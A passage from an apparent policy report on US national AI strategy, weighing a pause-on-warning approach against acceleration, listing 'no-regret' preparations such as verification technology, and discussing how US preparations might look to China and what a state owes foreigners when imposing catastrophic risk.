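If a warning is certain, this is 85, much better than either commitment. But if *w* is below 37.5%, the government would do better to seek a Moratorium at once. This dependence on a warning is the main weakness of Freedom of Action, because today's safety tests may not give one in time. The strategy also requires some decisions in advance, such as which test result would trigger a pause. Without them, it could differ from Acceleration only in having better emergency plans.

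Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that current American policy is mostly Acceleration and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, also recommend several "no-regret" steps, meaning ones that should be worthwhile whatever happens. Few preparations help in literally every case, but some come close:

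| Preparation | When it helps | Main cost | How a rival might see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology to verify agreements | Under any deal, and for judging rivals' progress | Research money and some loss of secrecy | Reassuring, if both sides can examine it |
| Repairs to essential software | Against criminals, hostile states and rogue AI | Continuing bills for hospitals and utilities | Mostly harmless |
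| Emergency plans and expert evaluators | In any crisis | Skilled staff whom companies also want | Mostly harmless |
| Better protection of model weights | In a race or during a pause | Slower research | Possibly a way to hide a bid for dominance |
| Armed forces built around AI | If restraint fails | Large sums and years of reorganisation | Racing |

Some of these measures are cheap. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, has a regular budget of roughly half a billion dollars a year, about 15% of what the US government spent on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. An AI inspectorate might cost more, but its budget would still be small compared with the cost of a single large data centre. Repairing old software and reorganising an army would cost far more than an inspectorate.

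### When preparation looks like racing

China might not believe that the United States was only keeping its options open. RAND's stated purpose includes securing American "geopolitical advantage", and China would see the United States building larger data centres, guarding its models better and teaching its army to use them, all of which a country preparing to dominate would also do. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout has a less threatening aim, which is to avoid disaster without trying to win.

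In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The question also applies to RAND's strategy. A government that wants flexibility without provoking an attack should start with preparations a rival can inspect, such as verification devices that Chinese engineers help to design. It could also publicly promise not to use AI against other states' nuclear forces, though China would need some way to check that it was keeping the promise.

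*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can benefit from advanced AI only if they can live alongside it without losing control of their own lives, and that this requires a reasonably stable security order among competing states. If this is right, a strategy that made the United States more capable but its rivals much more afraid could defeat its own purpose.

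### What a state owes to foreigners

All these strategies can impose risks on people who have no say in them. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* describes the problem using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the reason to prevent suffering, and reasons that come from a particular role, such as a president's duty to protect American citizens. Nagel thought both kinds were legitimate and that no argument could remove the conflict between them.

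The conflict is large for AI because Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. Suppose a hurried project added a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected loss would be about 82 million lives, of which about 3.4 million would be American. A president who counted only American lives might accept that risk for a large gain in national security. If the president gave each foreign life a tenth of the weight of an American one, the loss would count as about 11 million American lives, more than three times as many.

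A state can more easily justify helping its own citizens first than endangering other people for its citizens' benefit. For example, a government may spend its taxes on its own schools but may not poison a river that flows into another country. On this view, a risk of global catastrophe limits which strategies a state may choose, however much its own citizens would gain.

A president could reply that a more reckless country would otherwise impose the same risk, or that foreigners would also suffer if an authoritarian state won. That reply is somewhat persuasive if the rival really would go ahead. But it doesn't excuse a leader who refuses to find out whether the rival would accept a pause, or who takes risks that aren't needed to win.

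People outside the leading countries also have a claim to some of the benefits and a say in how AI is developed. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua reports that participants proposed sharing GPUs in regional pools. Sharing GPUs would give poorer countries more of the benefits, but it would not give a country like Barbados any influence over whether an American or Chinese developer trains a dangerous model.
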